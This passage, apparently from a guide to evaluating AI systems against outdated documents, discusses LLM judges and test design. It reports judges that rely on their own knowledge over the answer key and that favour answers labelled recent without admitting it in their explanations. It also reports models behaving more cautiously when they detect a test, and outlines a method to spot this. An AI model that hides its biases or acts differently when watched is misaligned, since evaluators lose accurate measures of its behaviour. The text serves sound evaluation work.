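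Developers often use a language model to compare answers with the key, but the model's own knowledge can be outdated. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that these judges tend to rely on their own knowledge when it conflicts with the key. A judge that learned the 30-day rule in training might therefore mark "60 days" wrong even if it matches the key. According to *Task Matters* (2025), using a stronger model as the judge may not solve this.

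Judges can also make the opposite mistake and favour an answer because it looks new. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges shifted towards answers labelled as recent and rarely mentioned this in their explanations. Such a judge might prefer "60 days" even when the question is about August 2024.

For short answers, a simple program can check the number or name instead. For longer ones, Sobhani and colleagues had three models answer fixed yes-or-no questions about each response. A program then calculated the score, giving no credit if the answer needed one date and got it wrong. The results agreed with two experts' ratings 94% of the time. People should still check a sample, because model judges can be lenient. Of the 300 medical answers that doctors reviewed, GPT-5 rated 57% as complete and the doctors rated 52% as complete.

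A test may also overstate how well a model handles outdated documents if the model detects that it is being tested. Lai and Huang found that warning models about misleading passages, and telling them to prioritise their own knowledge, restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced. A model that detects a test might become equally cautious without a warning.

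To check for this, the developer can put the same documents into an ordinary task, such as drafting a reply to the customer with the coat. If the model uses the expired deadline more often there than when asked directly, the direct questions may have made it unusually careful. The ordinary task might also be harder, so the developer should repeat the comparison with documents that are entirely current. If accuracy drops in the ordinary task only with the old documents, the direct test probably overestimates how well the system handles them.
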